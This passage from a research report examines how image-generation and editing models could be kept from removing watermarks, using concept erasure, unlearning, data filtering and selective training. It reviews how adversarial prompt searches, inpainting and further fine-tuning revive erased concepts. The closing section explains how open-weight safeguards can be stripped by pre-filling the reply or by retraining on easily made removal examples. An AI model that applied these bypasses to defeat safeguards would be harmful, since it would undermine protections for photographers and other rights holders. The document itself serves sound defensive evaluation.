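
With ordinary prompts, all six methods seem to erase the concept. The search brought it back in most pictures from UCE and ESD-x. It brought the concept back much less often with STEREO and gradient ascent, but those two methods also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

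In a test closer to image editing, Lu and colleagues covered part of a picture of the erased concept and had the model fill in the gap. Task Vector had resisted the search well, but the model it was applied to still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. An image editor always has a picture to work from, so erasure that works against written prompts may fail when a user uploads a photograph.

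Erasure can also damage related concepts while missing versions of the one it targets. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects in different sizes, colours and materials. Accuracy on concepts the model should have kept fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%. Erasing "red car", for instance, affected red buses. When the researchers erased a broad category such as "vehicle", specific kinds such as cars still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six categories.

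Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that erasing a concept mainly affects those close to it. Erasing Van Gogh should therefore do little harm to a model used mostly for unrelated images. But the concepts close to watermarks probably include the captions, date stamps and old logos that customers legitimately want to remove, so erasing watermarks could interfere with those edits.

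Researchers have since extended erasure to newer image generators. *EraseAnything++* (2026) adapts the 2023 target to Flux, which does not predict noise the same way. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) calculates the change to the weights without further training and also works on a Flux model. It still describes suppressing a concept and preserving related ones as "inherently coupled".

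*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) reports that existing erasure methods become inefficient as the number of concepts grows and can reduce overall picture quality. Its method groups similar concepts, such as macaws and bald eagles, and erases each group together. A developer that wanted to cover every agency and school photographer by name would need a very long list, and the names would have little in common visually.

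### Erased concepts that return

Developers and users often train a finished model further, for example to teach it a new style. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that this can bring back erased concepts even when the new pictures don't show them. In one experiment, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion and then trained it on pictures of other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and trained it on other objects. The table shows how often the model could draw what they had erased, for four of the seven erasure methods they tried.

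| Method | Celebrities, before and after further training | Objects, before and after further training |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

UCE hardly changed, although it performed worst in Lu and colleagues' search for hidden inputs. Developers therefore can't assume that a concept that stays erased in one kind of test will stay erased in another.

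Suriyakumar and colleagues also proved, for a simplified diffusion model, that some of the erased concept must return if further training changes the weights in any direction the erasure used. Even a small overlap is enough, and in some directions a small push can move the weights a long way.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tried to reduce this overlap. Their method finds attention heads, small components of the model, that change little during ordinary further training. It leaves 30 of these unchanged and puts the erasure elsewhere. They erased guns from Stable Diffusion, then trained it further on four pictures of a dog. In one test, the success rate of adversarial prompts rose from 20% to 51% for ESD but only from 10% to 16% for the new method. Without the protected heads, the new method's rate rose from 4% to 44%.

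This helps prevent an erased concept from returning by accident, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor existing ones can guarantee that it stays erased if somebody deliberately trains the model on that concept again.

### Whether an editing operation can be erased

Removing a watermark is an operation that turns one picture into another. No published study appears to have erased a single operation from an image-editing model. *GrOCE* (2025) erases the verb "run", among other concepts, using a prompt about a running boy, but running is something a picture shows. *ACE* (2025) covers editing, but it aims to stop users from adding erased content, such as a protected character, to a picture.

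Erasing the concept "watermark" in the usual way could make a model remove more watermarks, because an editing model that redraws the whole picture has to be able to draw an agency's name to keep it.

A developer could instead treat the request "remove the watermark" as the concept. In the formula above, x would include the uploaded photograph and c would be the request. With η at 1, training would push the model beyond leaving the photograph unchanged and towards the opposite of the edit, though it is unclear what that would be. Setting η to 0 would teach the model to respond as if the user had typed nothing, which is closer to what the developer wants. Nobody seems to have tested either version.

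*VisualErase* (2026) notes that many erasure methods redirect what a model draws in response to particular words. Such a method might prevent watermark removal when the prompt is "remove the watermark" but still allow it when the prompt is "clean this up". Changing the layers that don't depend on the prompt might cover both requests, but could also make the model worse at removing other lettering.

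In the closest trial on editing models, *SecureT2I*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) divided pictures of faces, bedrooms and churches into permitted and forbidden groups. They trained the model to match its earlier edits for permitted pictures and to return something vague, such as a blurred copy, for forbidden ones. The training combined the errors on the two groups, with a weight on each to set the balance between blocking and usefulness.

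Three older unlearning methods also degraded permitted edits. In the worst case, a measure of how well the edited pictures matched the request fell from 0.66 to 0.41. The new method degraded edits to forbidden pictures while largely preserving edits to other pictures, and it outperformed the older methods on pictures not used in training. But it blocks every edit to a forbidden picture, so a customer could not even brighten an agency's preview.

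Related work shows that a model can lose the ability to inpaint some pictures but keep it for others. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models*, made models forget chosen pictures with very little loss of performance on the rest. *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization* (2024) reports the same pattern for models filling in the missing centre of a picture.

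A developer could adapt this approach to watermarks by pairing a removal request with an agency preview and using the unchanged preview as the training target. When the same request is paired with a date-stamped photo, the target would be the normal edit. This would test fairly directly whether a model can learn to leave ownership marks in place without losing the ability to remove other things.

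### Data filtering

OpenAI filtered all pictures of people out of the training data for a version of GLIDE, its early image generator. The developers could not get this version to draw people, even in harmless pictures. Gandikota and colleagues cite DALL·E 2, from 2022, as an example of narrower filtering that excludes only undesirable kinds of picture.

Filtering the training data takes a lot of computation because the developer has to train the model again. Gandikota and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on data without explicit pictures, took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip). On a set of 4,703 prompts, it made 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Their erasure method reduced the number for version 1.4 to 134.

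Stable Diffusion 2.0 differed from version 1.4 in other ways too. For a cleaner comparison, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same text-to-image model on data sets that differed in size and in the share of unsafe pictures. Each model then drew 10,000 pictures, nine-tenths of them from prompts designed to produce unsafe results. With training sets of about eight million pictures, the results were:

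| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe pictures in the output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering the training data reduced unsafe output and did not measurably reduce picture quality, but much of the problem remained. Even after the researchers removed every training picture that any of four safety classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the output was unsafe. They suspect that the model combines harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures.

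Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) examined the same difficulty in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They argue that removing abusive pictures alone is not enough, because a model can combine what it learned separately about children and about adult content. They therefore tested filtering out all pictures of children, and measured the results using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abusive content.

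The best of more than 20 detection methods found only 94% of the pictures of children. Creţu and colleagues concluded that current filtering gives limited protection when the developer keeps the weights private and none when it publishes them. The models trained on filtered data were also worse at generating related harmless subjects, such as playgrounds.

Watermarks are even harder to filter out. If the rate Lee and colleagues found by checking images by hand holds across LAION-5B, the dataset contains about 787 million watermarked pictures. A detector that caught 94% of them would miss about 47 million, and LAION's own watermark score caught only about half.

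Filtering watermarked images out of the training data would mainly stop a model from adding watermarks to new images. If the ability to remove watermarks comes from general image repair, the developer would have to filter out examples of repair that are harmless in themselves and often valuable.

Filtering out before-and-after examples of removal might not eliminate watermark removal either, though it might weaken it. *Bootstrap Your Generator* (2026) describes an editing model trained without any before-and-after pairs. It learned partly from a text-to-image model and overall did at least as well as models trained on millions of pairs. It was weaker at removing objects, because the caption of the finished picture leaves out the object to be removed. If the original caption is "a cat on a sofa", the new one is "a sofa", which doesn't specify that the cat should be removed.

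### Separating watermark removal from useful edits

The strongest evidence for retraining is that a model can learn to treat similar requests differently. Wu and colleagues' model edited some pictures normally and spoiled others, and Janus-Pro refused to draw one subject but still drew others. A model may therefore be able to keep the skill of removing watermarks but learn not to use it on an agency's preview. This would require good training examples and wouldn't stop a determined user, but it could discourage parents who just want to avoid paying for a school photograph.

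Weakening the repainting skill itself looks much less promising, since the methods that removed concepts most thoroughly also did the most damage elsewhere.

Suppose a product receives 1,000 removal requests, 100 of them infringing. If erasure worked as well and did as much harm as it did for Gandikota and colleagues' ten objects, it would prevent about 66 infringing removals and spoil about 135 legitimate ones. The harm could well be greater for watermarks, because date stamps resemble watermarks much more closely than objects such as golf balls and churches resemble each other.

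Even selective training would have some of the same limits as written rules. A school photographer's surname may look just like a caption, and the model still can't determine whether a customer has bought a licence.

Developers could also try to preserve proof of ownership instead of the visible mark. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) describes a way to keep invisible watermarks readable after an edit. With the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext, software could still detect the watermark in 97.8% to 100% of pictures, and the edits looked almost the same. This could help an agency trace a photograph after someone erased the agency's name from it, but it would not stop that person from using the picture without paying.

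### Open-weight models

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, a local copy of the Qwen editor, run without any company's filters, carried out every request, including harmful ones. The API version blocked 6.8% of requests involving unsafe pictures, but it returned error messages when it did, which suggests a filter separate from the model.

Changes to the weights stay with the model when someone downloads it, and they may be enough if that person uses it unmodified. But further training can weaken them unintentionally. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model further on a small set of entirely safe photographs, its rate of unsafe images rose by 8.7 percentage points. A user who trains an image-editing model to draw a family pet could likewise weaken a restraint on watermark removal without knowing it was there.

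People with access to the weights can remove the restraint more directly. They can start the model's reply with the picture marker, as Aerni and colleagues did, or train the model to remove watermarks again. Training examples are easy to make, since anyone can lay a logo over a clean photograph and keep both versions. Creţu and colleagues found that further training could bring back a missing concept even after perfect filtering.

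A developer also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so anyone who prefers the old version can keep using it after a more restricted one is published. Programs built to remove watermarks are freely available too, so restricting one open model may inconvenience its legitimate users more than it protects photographers.
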